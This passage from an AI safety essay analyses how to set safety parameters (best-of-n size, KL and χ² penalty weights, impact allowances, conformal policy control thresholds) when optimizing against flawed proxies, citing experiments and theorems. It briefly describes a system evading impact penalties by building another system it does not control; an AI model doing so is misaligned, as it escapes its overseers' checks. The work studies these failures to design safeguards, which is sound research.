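| Impact weight λ (allowance R = 1/λ) | How much more impact the mildest catastrophe has than a useful plan; how much useful plans differ in task utility | Any R that permits useful plans but no catastrophes |
| KL coefficient κ | How large the proxy's errors are compared with the usual spread of its scores | Larger errors call for a larger κ; an exact formula exists only for a related penalty |
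| Pessimism weight k | The typical error σ in an estimated value | With normal errors, k = 2 puts the true value above the low estimate 98% of the time |

Calibration errors of the same size can have very different effects, depending on the method. If the base policy does harm twice as often as the designer thought, a quantilizer's limit on harm also doubles. Halving q at most doubles the chance of any output, as does doubling n in best-of-n, so neither parameter can cause a sudden jump in harm. If σ is twice the designer's estimate, a pessimism weight of 2 works like a weight of 1, and the chance that a true value lies below its pessimistic estimate rises from 2% to 16%.

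The KL coefficient κ is more sensitive to error than the impact allowance R. In the exact solution, halving κ squares every change in relative odds, so a 1,000-fold increase in the odds of one answer over another becomes a million-fold increase. A mistake in R may change nothing until R leaves the safe range, at which point the system switches from a useful plan to a catastrophic one.

When harm is rare, even 100,000 judgments give only a rough estimate of its rate. If a designer judges 100,000 outputs of the base policy and finds ten harms, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 5 to 18 in 100,000.

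### A broad peak in best-of-n

Suppose that an output at proxy percentile u has a true value of u − u²⁰. The proxy is nearly right about most outputs, since u²⁰ is only 0.12 at the 90th percentile, but the output with the very highest score is worth nothing. Averaging over the percentiles that best-of-n selects gives

$$V(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+20},$$

which peaks near n = 4.5.

| n | 1 | 2 | 4 or 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
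|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true value | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

Any n from 2 to 10 loses at most 9% of the best value, while n = 100 loses 75%. HedgeTune would find the exact peak, but a designer who only knew that n should be between 2 and 10 would do almost as well.

The 9% figure makes the rough setting look slightly better than it is. The base policy already achieves 0.45, so a designer who picks n = 2 or n = 10 loses about a third of the improvement selection could have added.

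An error in estimating the proxy's flaw produces a proportionally smaller error in the setting. If the exponent is m, the peak is at n = √m. A designer who thinks the exponent is 80 when it is 20 picks n = 9, which is only about twice the best value, and loses 7%.

The range of good settings shrinks when the worst outputs do more damage. If the true value is u − 3u²⁰, the best setting is n = 2. Setting n = 3 is barely better than the base policy, and n = 10 gives an average value below zero.

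### The gap between useful plans and catastrophes

For the impact weight, there is a theorem about how much room for error a designer has. Alex Turner proved it, writing as TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* The system chooses the plan a that maximizes

$$u(a) - \frac{I(a)}{R},$$

where u is the plan's task utility, between 0 and 1, and I is its measured impact. A plan a′ with more utility and more impact than a overtakes it when

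$$R > \frac{I(a') - I(a)}{u(a') - u(a)}.$$

Under the domination criterion, only the extra utility and extra impact count. In TurnTrout's example, a person can mow a lawn for an hour for $20 or deliver newspapers for four hours for $45. The newspapers pay $11.25 an hour, but the three extra hours bring in only $25, or $8.33 an hour, so someone who values an hour at $10 should mow the lawn.

The criterion helps with safety because a catastrophe has to beat the useful plan that the system would otherwise choose. Suppose doing nothing has no utility and no impact, a useful plan has utility 0.7 and impact 1, and a catastrophe has utility 1 under the proxy and impact 10. The useful plan is then best for R between about 1.4 and 30. If the system instead maximized utility under a hard limit on impact, the useful plan would be best only for limits between 1 and 10.

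Designers rarely have a complete list of plans, so the theorem works with bounds. Let R_sat be an allowance by which a reasonable plan, meaning one that does the job well enough, is sure to have become the best choice. Let R_cat be an allowance below which no catastrophe can be the best choice. The plans have an α-buffer if

$$\frac{R_{\text{cat}}}{R_{\text{sat}}} \ge 1 + \alpha.$$

With a 1-buffer, for example, a designer can double the allowance from R_sat without reaching a catastrophe.

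Suppose the reasonable plans have utilities from u_low to u_high and impact of at most I_r, and that every catastrophe has impact of at least I_c. Compared with any plan that is worse than reasonable, the best reasonable plan adds at most I_r of impact and at least u_high − u_low of utility. It therefore wins once R reaches I_r/(u_high − u_low). Compared with doing nothing, a catastrophe adds at least I_c of impact and at most 1 of utility, so it can't win while R is below I_c. Dividing one bound by the other gives the condition for an α-buffer:

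$$\frac{I_c}{I_r}\,(u_{\text{high}} - u_{\text{low}}) \ge 1 + \alpha.$$

If catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of reasonable plans, and the utilities of reasonable plans differ by 0.3, the left side is 3 and the plans have a 2-buffer.

A refined version compares the catastrophe with a reasonable plan instead of with doing nothing. If the worst reasonable plan has utility 0.4, a catastrophe adds at least 9 I_r of impact and at most 0.6 of utility, so R_cat rises from 10 I_r to 15 I_r. R_sat is 3.33 I_r, which makes the ratio R_cat/R_sat 4.5. The post calls this "4.5-buffering", but by its own definition the ratio equals 1 + α, so α appears to be 3.5. An exercise in the same post fits this reading. It gives reasonable plans utilities from 0.5 to 0.7 and finds that a 2.6-buffer requires an impact ratio of 10, which makes 1 + α equal to 9 × 0.2/0.5 = 3.6.

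The error is harmless, since TurnTrout thinks even a 2-buffer is probably more than enough. The same assumptions support a larger buffer. The best reasonable plan has utility 0.7 and a catastrophe can add at most 0.3, so R_cat is 30 I_r and α is 8.

The designer's estimate of the impact ratio can therefore be quite poor. Under the refined version, there is still a 1-buffer if catastrophes turn out to have only 5 times the impact of reasonable plans. At 3 times, the refined version no longer guarantees a buffer.

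The theorem uses four numbers, two impacts and two utilities. Contrary to step 1 of the objection, nobody has to compare settings by harm. The designer still has to judge which plans count as catastrophes and estimate the smallest impact any of them has. TurnTrout calls this "informal reasoning about the right thing". That seems fair, but the theorem assumes an impact measure that gives catastrophes much higher impact than useful plans, and finding one is the harder problem.

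### Loosening from a cautious start

The size of the buffer also determines how fast a designer can safely raise the allowance R. TurnTrout recommends starting with a small allowance and raising it slowly. As long as no reasonable plan has appeared, R is below R_sat, so multiplying it by 1 + α or less keeps it below R_cat. With a 1-buffer (α = 1), the designer can double the allowance each time, and ten doublings are enough even if the first allowance is a thousand times too low.

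The designer loosens the allowance until the system does its job well enough, which requires an evaluator of usefulness. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people often know much more clearly what good they want from a system than what harms they want to prevent. If the designer has reason to believe the buffer exists, loosening the allowance this way doesn't require the harm evaluator that step 2 calls for.

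However, the buffer doesn't determine the starting value. TurnTrout illustrates this with an exercise about a team that has proved its plans have a 1-buffer and wants to start at R = 1. The problem is that R = 1 means nothing without a unit of impact. If the team changed its measure so that every impact was a thousandth as large, R = 1 would permit a thousand times as much.

TurnTrout suggests starting the allowance R at the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time. The starting value is safe if every catastrophe has more impact than making a paperclip, since a system that can gain at most 1 in utility never accepts an impact greater than R. With a 1-buffer, the increases are also safe, because none of them more than doubles R. But if the useful plan needs an allowance of a million paperclips, this method takes about a million steps, compared with 20 doublings.

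The limit on utility is essential. A commenter worried about a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would be worth the penalty at almost any allowance. TurnTrout replied that utility can't exceed 1. Armstrong and Levinstein also limit the system's utility, preferably to a level it can nearly reach without much difficulty, and put no limit on the penalty.

Their version of loosening, which lowers a high impact weight, has no guarantee of a buffer. In the earlier example, the useful and safe range of λ, from 4.3 to 4.6, is a buffer of just 0.07. Repeatedly halving λ from 100 skips this range, going from 6.25 to 3.1. Lowering λ by a constant proportion of just under 7% would reach it in 46 trials instead of about 950, but choosing that proportion requires knowing the range in advance, as choosing a fixed step does.

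A very cautious setting can also be dangerous. Naiff and Goel describe a self-driving car approaching a bend. If the penalty measures departures from the result of doing nothing from now on, a tiny allowance makes the car crash. If the baseline is instead the state of the world when the system was switched on, the system has a reason to undo changes that people make.

### Which penalties tolerate a badly chosen weight

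For penalties on moving away from the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues derive a weight from the size of the proxy's errors. Their penalty is the square root of the χ² divergence. To calculate this divergence, take how many times likelier each outcome has become, average over the new policy's outcomes, and subtract one. An outcome that has become 1,000 times likelier contributes 999 to this average, but it contributes only 6.9 to the KL divergence, which uses the logarithm. The χ² penalty is therefore much harsher on outputs that used to be rare. Their weight is

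$$c = \sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2},$$

where σ is now the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and r is the correlation there between the proxy and the true reward. With this weight, any policy whose penalized score is higher than the base policy's is also at least as good as the base policy on the true reward.

A rough value of r is enough for this formula. The weight is 0.95σ when r = 0.3, 0.87σ when r = 0.5 and 0.60σ when r = 0.8. A designer who knows only that the correlation is positive can use σ itself.

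The experiments only partly agreed with the theory. The team trained policies at a range of weights, with five runs for each, in the three simulations and the language model described earlier, and in a simple simulated garden. In the garden, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler. At c = σ, the blood-sugar controller's median true reward was −113 thousand, worse than the base policy's −73 thousand. The theorem should rule this out, so the cause is probably an approximation in training, such as the network that estimated the divergence.

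The table gives the weights at which the median true reward beat the base policy's, ignoring two very small shortfalls inside the ranges. A star means the range reaches the highest weight tested and may extend further.

| Environment | χ² penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.0008 to 0.08 (100-fold) | 0.025 to 0.08 (3-fold) |
| Traffic | 0.00002 to 0.0002 (10-fold*) | 0.0001 to 0.01 (100-fold*) |
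| Pandemic policy | 0.0016 to 0.08 (50-fold*) | 0.012 to 1.2 (100-fold*) |
| Blood sugar | 0.005 to 0.025 (5-fold) | 0.006 to 0.03 (5-fold) |
| Tomato garden | 0.0025 to 0.05 (20-fold*) | 0.08 to 16 (200-fold*) |

Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that the χ² penalty tends to tolerate a badly chosen weight better than the KL penalty does. For the language model, one of the five runs at the best KL weight went wrong, and an AI judge preferred its answers to the base model's only 12% of the time. At the best χ² weight, the judge preferred each of the five runs' answers 52% to 54% of the time.

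The results in the other environments are inconclusive. The KL ranges there are at least as wide, but the team tried much larger KL weights and stopped at σ for the χ² penalty. At σ, the χ² penalty still beat the base policy in three of the four environments. Its best true reward was higher than KL's in every row of the table.

A designer who aims for the best weight may end up close to a cliff. In five of the table's ten cases, the best weight was also the lowest that beat the base policy. In the traffic simulation, halving the KL weight from its best value of 0.0001 took the true reward from −1.25 to −53, compared with −2.28 for the base policy. Weights above the best one usually cost much less, and at 0.01, a hundred times the best value, the result was still slightly better than the base policy. So a rough weight is usually good enough only if the error is on the cautious side, although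 the blood-sugar controller did worse than its base policy at both extremes. (How far to err towards caution is a separate question.)

Which divergence a penalty measures can matter more than the penalty's weight. The penalties in the table apply to the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes there. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalized only the change in each choice, the resulting policy didn't beat the base policy on blood sugar at any weight, and it didn't clearly beat it on pandemic policy. Small changes in each choice can add up. If a policy has a 1% chance per step of entering a bad state it can't leave, it has a 39% chance of being there after 50 steps. Raising the chance per step to 2% adds only 0.004 of KL divergence per step, but it raises the chance after 50 steps to 64%.

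They also prove that no penalty on individual choices, whatever its weight, can guarantee an improvement on the base policy in every environment. They expect the difference between the two ways of measuring to matter for models that hold long conversations or use tools, but the two are equivalent for a language model that gives a single answer.

*ODIN* (2024), an earlier attempt to tune language-model training, was less encouraging. It studies a flaw in reward models, which tend to score longer answers higher, so that training makes answers longer without making them better. The team trained models with many combinations of settings and compared the best quality they could get at each average length. A larger KL coefficient kept answers from growing too long, but it also kept the model close to its starting point and lowered its quality score. A tighter cap on how much likelier an answer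 could become in one update raised the score by about 2.5 points, on a scale where 50 means as good as the starting model. Once the team also capped the reward, the KL coefficient hardly mattered, and the best cap on updates became harder to identify. They concluded that a simple rule for tuning these settings is hard to find.

This is compatible with the wide ranges in the table because the team was aiming for the best trade-off between quality and length, which is much harder than beating the base policy. But it suggests that a rough value for one parameter may stop being good enough when a designer changes another.

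*ODIN* got better results by repairing the proxy. It trained a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, then discarded the length output before training the policy. This beat the tuned settings, even though those came from a wider search. The repair resembles the objection's advice to optimize directly against harm, but it was possible only because the researchers knew the flaw, and length is unusually easy to measure.

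### Where a rough setting is not enough

The gap between useful plans and catastrophes is narrow when the task requires large changes. Rebuilding a city's water system has far more impact than sorting files, but the mildest catastrophe has the same impact in both cases. Suppose catastrophes have only 2.5 times the impact of reasonable plans, whose utilities again run from 0.4 to 0.7. The refined ratio is then 1.5 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.75, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A safe allowance may still exist, but the designer would have to find it by careful comparison, which is what the objector says calibration requires.

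A sharp cliff is a serious problem when the designer can't risk going over it. Laidlaw and colleagues found theirs by repeatedly causing traffic jams in a simulation. A designer whose system acts in the real world would need to know roughly where the cliff is before testing, and the size of the proxy's errors on ordinary behaviour is an imperfect guide to that.

Settling for a rough value of R doesn't help when the impact measure scores catastrophes as lower-impact than useful plans. Naiff and Goel discuss a system that measures impact by the movement of large objects. It calculates that its actions have pushed the Earth slightly off balance, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Compared with moving that much mass, killing every human counts as a trivial impact. If the useful plan has a measured impact of 100 and the catastrophe has 10, and the catastrophe also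 has the higher proxy utility, the system prefers the catastrophe to the useful plan at every value of R.

A measure can also miss a catastrophe when another system causes it. Some impact penalties discourage a system from gaining power, but Naiff and Goel report that the system can get around them by building another system that it doesn't control, because the penalties don't cover what the new system does.

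Armstrong and Levinstein hope to prevent misranking by tracking millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. A system could then hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them, and each added variable makes it harder to find a harmful plan that disturbs none. This would probably widen the gap between useful plans and catastrophes. But someone has to choose the variables, and if they leave out the ones a catastrophe would change, setting R more precisely won't help.

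## Calibrating on data from a policy already known to be safe

A designer without a good impact measure may still have recorded outputs from an older policy that has run for a while with an acceptable harm rate. These outputs are evidence about harm, and collecting them added no new risk. Prinster and colleagues label such outputs for harm and use the labels to decide how far a new policy may depart from the old one, a method they call conformal policy control.

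### Conformal risk control

The method builds on an older one, from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which chooses a setting so that the average loss stays below a limit. Say a program flags scans for a doctor to check, and its developers will accept missing 5% of tumours. Lowering the program's threshold catches more tumours and gives the doctor more scans to read. The developers try thresholds on n past scans with tumours and pick the least cautious threshold s for which

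$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(s) + B\Big) \le \alpha,$$

where L_i(s) is the loss on scan i, B is the largest possible loss and α is the average loss they will tolerate. A miss costs 1 here, so B = 1. With 500 scans and α = 5%, the threshold may miss at most 24 tumours.

The extra B stands for the unknown loss on the next scan. If the developers knew that loss, they could pick a threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 scans was at most α. If the old and new scans come from the same source in no particular order, the next scan is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold would also be at most α. Assuming the worst possible loss leads to a threshold at least as cautious, and extra caution never adds a miss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

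The last step requires that the loss not rise as the setting gets more cautious. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) lists this among the method's assumptions, along with bounded losses and a most cautious action that always meets the target. It also gives a way to improve any valid procedure of this kind.

### From a threshold to a policy

In conformal policy control, the user first states a tolerated harm rate α. The designer needs a safe policy π₀ whose true harm rate is at most α, and a new policy π₁ that someone has optimized in any way they like. The method then caps each output's probability under the new policy at b times its probability under the safe one, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

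$$\pi_b(y) = \frac{\min\{\pi_1(y),\; b\,\pi_0(y)\}}{\psi(b)}.$$

The divisor ψ(b) is the share of the new policy's probability that remains after the cap. Prinster and colleagues write β for the clipping level b, but dividing by ψ(b) can make an output more than b times as likely as it was under the safe policy, so the likelihood-ratio bound is β = b/ψ(b).

A question might have three possible answers, A, B and C, of which only B is harmful. The safe policy gives these answers with probabilities of 90%, 2% and 8%, and the new policy gives them with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%.

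| Clipping level b | A | B (harmful) | C | True bound β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 90% | 2% | 8% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 5 |
| 5 | 17% | 17% | 67% | 8.3 |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 10 |

Harm rises to 17% and then falls back to 10%, so a more cautious setting isn't always safer. Standard conformal risk control can't handle this because its proof assumes that more caution never increases harm.

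To estimate harm at each b, the method reweights the safe policy's labelled outputs. Output i has a harm label ℓ_i and a weight w_i = π_b(y_i)/π₀(y_i), which is how many times likelier it becomes under the clipped policy. The padded estimate of harm is

$$\hat H(b) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + w_{\max} B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}},$$

where w_max is the largest weight the next output could have. As before, the next output counts as if it did the worst possible harm.

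Reweighting shows whether the new policy is more or less likely than the safe one to produce harmful outputs. Suppose ten of 500 labelled outputs are harmful, the weights add up to 500, and β is 20. The padded estimate of the harm rate is 4.0% if the harmful outputs each have a weight of 0.1, 5.8% if each has a weight of 1, and 42% if each has a weight of 20. The quantilizer's bound is 40% in every case because it depends only on β and the safe policy's 2% harm rate.

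The search starts at the smallest b, where the clipped policy is the safe one, and raises b step by step until the padded estimate first exceeds α. It then keeps the last level that passed. In the three-answer example with exact harm rates and α = 12%, the search stops at b = 1.5, although levels above about 8 would also meet the limit. The search gives up those levels to protect against the winner's curse, because stopping at the first failure keeps it from reaching a bolder setting that only looks safe by chance. On simulated losses of this kind, the ordinary procedure, which searches from bold to cautious, exceeded its targets, and the reversed search met them.

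At deployment, the system draws an output from the new policy and keeps it with probability min{1, bπ₀/π₁}; otherwise it draws again. In the example, it keeps one draw in four at b = 1.5. The same two policies work for any tolerance α, so changing α requires a new b but no new training.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected harm of the policy they deploy is at most

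$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen clipping level when one labelled output replaces another. With α = 5% and B = 1, the limit is about 6% if ε is 1%, and 14.5% if ε is 10%. So the method enforces the stated tolerance exactly only if the choice of b is perfectly stable. That can fail badly in a small sample. With 500 outputs and β = 20, changing the label of one output with the maximum weight moves the padded estimate by almost four percentage points.

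The extra term reflects a real possibility that the expected loss will exceed the target. In a constructed example of the more general method, the search has four settings and three cases, and each case does the most damage at a different setting. Whichever case comes up next, the other two make its worst setting look acceptable, and the expected loss is one and a half times the target. Clipping rules out one source of this problem, since changing b by 1% changes an output's probability by at most about 1%, but the stability of the choice still has to be assumed or estimated. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), a parallel attempt to drop the same assumption, also depends on a form of stability.

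Harm must also have an upper limit, and the designer must be able to compute how likely each policy makes each output. The questions or situations the system encounters must keep coming from the same distribution, or the designer may need to recalibrate. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too much computation over several rounds of improvement. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat all the earlier policies as one mixture and estimate w_max from a sample of the new policy's outputs.

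They say that the safe-policy requirement is weaker than it looks, because any baseline works if its harm rate is at most α, and a user who knows little can choose a loose α. This is fair, but somebody has to learn the baseline's harm rate from a harm evaluator.

The guarantee is also an average, over both the situations and the possible sets of calibration data. If a tenth of the questions are difficult, a policy that does harm on 41% of those and 1% of the rest meets a 5% limit. Other methods guarantee that the limit holds with, say, 95% probability, but they usually have to be more cautious.

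### The floor on rare harms

Padding limits how low a harm rate the method can certify. In ordinary conformal risk control, n labelled cases with no harm still give an estimate of B/(n + 1). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes this limit as a condition of its theorem, which for losses between 0 and 1 amounts to α > 1/(n + 1). With 500 cases, the limit is about 0.2%.

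The floor is higher for a clipped policy because the imaginary next output also has a weight. Once the cap affects at least one of the sampled outputs, w_max in the formula equals β. The other weights average about 1 on the safe policy's data, so they add up to about n. If no labelled output is harmful, the estimate is then

$$\frac{\beta}{n+\beta}.$$

| Labelled outputs, none harmful | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 | β = 100 |
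|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.20% | 0.99% | 3.8% | 17% |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.10% | 0.40% | 2.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.20% |

At β = 20, 500 outputs with no failures cannot certify a risk below about 4%. The lowest certifiable risk is higher if 20 is the clipping level b in the paper's notation. If 80% of the new policy's probability remains after clipping at b = 20, the true bound is 25 and the lowest certifiable risk is 4.8%.

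The weights don't always add up to n, either. If the clipped policy puts 90% of its probability on outputs that together have a 4.5% probability under the safe policy, a sample of 500 from the safe policy contains about 22 of them on average. If the sample contains only 18, the weights add up to about 410 instead of 500, and the floor rises to 4.6%.

As a rule of thumb, certifying a harm rate of at most α takes at least β/α harmless outputs. For a limit of one in 10,000 at β = 20, this is 200,000 outputs. Long outputs make this harder, because small increases in the probability of each token multiply into a large β.

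The size of the worst harm matters as much as its frequency. If a minor harm has a loss of 1 and a disaster has a loss of 1,000, the padding term is 1,000 times larger than it would be for minor harms alone. Even at β = 1, 500 harmless outputs are then not enough to certify an average loss below about 2, which is equivalent to two minor harms per output. A designer can get a useful limit by leaving disasters out of the loss, but that limit covers only minor harms.

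### What the experiments found

The first experiment tests the general method on medical question answering. The method sets a confidence threshold for individual claims, and there is no new policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered more than 4,800 medical questions, GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had marked each claim true or false against a reference answer. The program removes claims below the threshold, and the loss is the fraction of the remaining claims that are false. A stricter threshold can increase the loss. If the claim with the highest confidence in an answer is false and the next three are true, keeping all four gives a loss of 25%, and keeping only the first gives 100%.

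Prinster and colleagues calibrated on 70% of the questions and tested on the rest, using 25 random splits and 20 targets for the share of false claims, from 0.5% to 10%. The share stayed at or below every target. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. But GPT-3.5-Turbo graded its own answers, so the result covers only the false claims it could recognize.

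The second experiment applied policy control to active learning, in which a system chooses which records to learn from next. The three datasets covered a robot arm, noise from aircraft wings and medical spending. The system tended to choose records whose outcomes it was less certain about, and the team had constructed a rule that made unusual records more likely to be forbidden. The method kept forbidden choices to the 20% limit while the system's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without any limit.

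Each run began with only 48 records, about ten of them for calibration. By the floor formula, even ten permitted records would allow a β of at most about 2.5. A β that small keeps the policy very close to the starting policy, but it was apparently enough for learning to continue.

The third experiment is closest to how developers train language models. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial task that imitates protein design, where certain neighbouring symbols make a sequence infeasible. The safe policy learned from about 100,000 scored sequences from a simple evolutionary search. The team then improved this policy over 20 rounds of direct preference optimization. More than 80% of its outputs soon became infeasible without policy control. When the team applied policy control, the infeasible share followed the stated tolerance and the sequences still improved.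 Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better results than no limit, probably because the system wasted fewer trials.

The 80% figure is weak evidence about typical training, since Prinster and colleagues chose the training method because earlier work had found that it handles infeasible outputs poorly. But the figure is relevant to step 4 of the objection, the recommendation to optimize against harm directly. The scores used to build the training pairs gave every infeasible sequence the worst possible value. If the pairs included such sequences, the training data contained information about the harm, and the optimized model still produced mostly infeasible outputs.

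A further test compared policy control with a standard optimizer that tries to learn which choices are forbidden. The team ran the optimizer at three levels of randomness, as a designer would when tuning by trial and error. It far exceeded the 40% limit at all three. Policy control stayed well below the limit at all three and scored about as well or better on the task.

All of these harms are common, easy to check and do no real damage in the laboratory. The experiments support the claim that the method can keep such harms near a stated rate, but they don't test it on rare or severe harms.

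### How far this answers the objection

Conformal policy control accepts step 1, since it compares settings by harm, but it needs much less from the evaluator than step 3 assumes. The evaluator judges only outputs that the safe policy produced, which people have the most experience judging. The evaluator could be just a list of 500 labelled answers, which can't score any other answer. A designer could train a classifier on the list and optimize against that, but the classifier would be another proxy.

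The optimizer also never trains on the labels used to set the bound. The method splits the safe policy's data into training and calibration sets. The only search that uses the calibration labels runs over a single number, b, and the padding and the stopping rule make it hard for that search to overfit them.

Errors in the labels still carry over to the new policy. If the evaluator misses a fifth of harms at random, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of 6.25%. A blind spot is much more serious. Suppose the evaluator always misses one kind of harm, which appears in one of every 1,000 outputs from the safe policy. With β = 20, the new policy may cause this harm in up to 2% of its outputs, and the padded estimate won't include it. Conformal policy control therefore depends on an evaluator that can recognize the important harms in familiar outputs, and it doesn't protect against harms absent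 from those outputs.

### When nobody can observe the harm

Sometimes no evaluator could label the harm, even in principle. A patient who takes a drug and gets worse may have got worse without it, and nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) deals with this case. Its base policy is to treat no one, and it defines a person as harmed if treatment turns what would have been a good outcome into a bad one. Its method decides whom to treat so that the probability of treating and harming the next person is at most α.

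The method uses data from a randomized experiment and counts every possible harm. A treated person with a bad outcome may have been harmed, and an untreated person with a good outcome might have been harmed if treated. Harm is ruled out for everyone else. This overstates harm, so for each kind of person the method uses whichever group, treated or untreated, gives the smaller count. If 70% of similar people do well with the treatment and 20% do well without it, the treated group allows for harm in up to 30% of them. The untreated group lowers that limit to 20%, because the treatment can only harm people who would have done well without it.

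The method then ranks people by estimated benefit per unit of possible harm. For a new person it calculates

$$p = \frac{1+H}{1+m},$$

where m is the number of calibration people and H is how many of them may have been harmed and rank at least as favourably as the new person. The system treats the new person if p ≤ α. With m = 400 and α = 2.5%, it treats anyone for whom H is nine or less. The guarantee holds even if the estimates behind the ranking are poor, although poor estimates lead the system to treat fewer of the people it could help. It does require that new people come from the same population. Where the data don't come from an experiment, the guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples, and only if at least one of two statistical models is accurate.

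Jin and Egami applied the method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 afterwards, and α was 2.5%. Of the 667 people in the test group, the two versions of the method selected 605 and 615 for the conversation. Their estimated harm rates were 2.5% and 2.1%, respectively, compared with 3.9% if everyone had the conversation. The estimated share of good outcomes was about 25% with either version, compared with 27% if everyone had the conversation and 10% if no one did.

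They conclude that treating everyone breaks the limit, but their figures don't establish this. The 3.9% is an estimate of an upper bound on harm, so the true rate could be below 2.5%, and each estimate has an uncertainty of about one percentage point. The study does show that a designer can choose a cautious cut-off without being able to tell whether any particular person was harmed. This challenges step 2 of the objection more than conformal policy control does, because conformal policy control needs a harm label for every calibration output.

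The guarantee limits harm as a share of the whole population, so it can be weak for the people who receive the treatment. Treating a random 2.5% of people meets a 2.5% limit even if the treatment harms every one of them. This matters little in the conspiracy study, where the method treated more than 90% of the group.

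## Choosing a setting when too little caution costs more than too much

Jin and Egami's method counts every harm that might have happened, so it treats fewer people than it could. The last reply to the circularity objection, which disputes step 5, applies the same caution to choosing the parameter itself. If too little caution is much worse than too much, a designer can pick a cautious value without knowing exactly where the overoptimization threshold is.

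Deciding how cautious the setting should be is a standard problem in decision theory. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) describes the general solution, the Bayes act, which is the action with the lowest expected loss under your own probabilities. Finding it requires a loss for each combination of action and outcome and a probability for each outcome, but it doesn't require anything that can score a system's outputs.

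### The rule for linear costs

Let T be the threshold for best-of-n, and let F(n) be the probability, in the designer's opinion, that T is at most n. Suppose each draw beyond the threshold costs c_over and each draw short of it costs c_under. The expected cost of a setting n is

$$C(n) = c_{\text{over}}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(n-T,0)] + c_{\text{under}}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(T-n,0)].$$

Raising n slightly does damage at the rate c_over if n has already passed the threshold, which has probability F(n). Otherwise it brings a benefit at the rate c_under. The designer should keep raising n until the two balance, so that c_over F(n) = c_under (1 − F(n)), or

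$$F(n^*) = \frac{c_{\text{under}}}{c_{\text{under}} + c_{\text{over}}}.$$

The best setting is therefore a quantile of the designer's belief about T (unrelated to a quantilizer's q). If overshooting is nine times as bad as undershooting, the fraction is 1/10, and the designer picks the 10th percentile, the value that T has a 10% chance of falling below. For a parameter where larger means more cautious, such as the KL coefficient κ, the fraction has c_over in the numerator, and the same ratio gives the 90th percentile.

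Francis Edgeworth used similar reasoning in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should hold against random withdrawals. *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) uses the example of a dam, whose best height is a quantile of the predicted flood level. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) applies the rule to setting reserves for electricity grids with renewable energy, and notes that it also holds for some nonlinear costs. For instance, a designer who counts the cost per doubling of n instead of per draw gets the same percentile, and so the same setting.

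The belief about T also stays separate from the costs. *Exploring Prediction Uncertainty in Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2016) recommends training one model of the uncertainty and reading a different quantile from it whenever the costs change, instead of retraining. Likewise, two designers who agree about T but disagree about the costs can work from one distribution. They disagree about how large a chance of overshooting to accept, which is a preference, like the harm tolerance a user states in conformal policy control.

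### What the rule gives for best-of-n

Suppose the designer's belief about T is lognormal with a median of 10 and a log standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of T is then normally distributed, and T has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 3.7 and 27. The table gives the best n for this belief and for a narrower and a wider one with the same median.

| Cost of overshooting : undershooting | Accepted chance of overshooting | Log s.d. 0.5 | Log s.d. 1 | Log s.d. 2 |
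|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 : 1 | 10% | 5.3 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 99 : 1 | 1% | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A value of 1 or less means using the base policy without optimization. A threshold below 1 corresponds to a proxy that makes things worse from the first extra draw. Fractional values can be handled in practice with best-of-Poisson, a variant proposed by Khalaf and colleagues that takes one draw plus a random number of further draws averaging μ. Setting μ = 1.8 gives 2.8 draws on average, and by their formula no output becomes more than 2.8 times as likely as under the base policy.

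At 9 to 1, the rule roughly halves the expected loss without requiring the designer to judge any outputs. If one forgone draw counts as 1 unit, the expected loss under the middle belief is 30.3 at the median setting, n = 10, and 14.6 at the cautious setting, n = 3. But 13.6 of those 14.6 units are forgone benefit, and the base policy, which gives up on optimization altogether, has an expected loss of 15.5, only slightly more than the cautious setting.

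Under the middle belief, any ratio above about 93 to 1 leads to the base policy, so at 99 to 1 the system is no longer useful. People who worry about catastrophes would probably set the ratio far higher. The reply to step 5 therefore works best for moderate harms. For severe harms, it still gives the designer a reason to choose a particular value, but that value makes the system pointless.

Narrowing the belief to a log standard deviation of 0.5 reduces the expected loss at 9 to 1 from 14.6 units to 7.1, and the best setting at 99 to 1 is then 3.1. Narrowing it usually takes evidence about harm, so even a designer who can manage without an evaluator has a good reason to want one.

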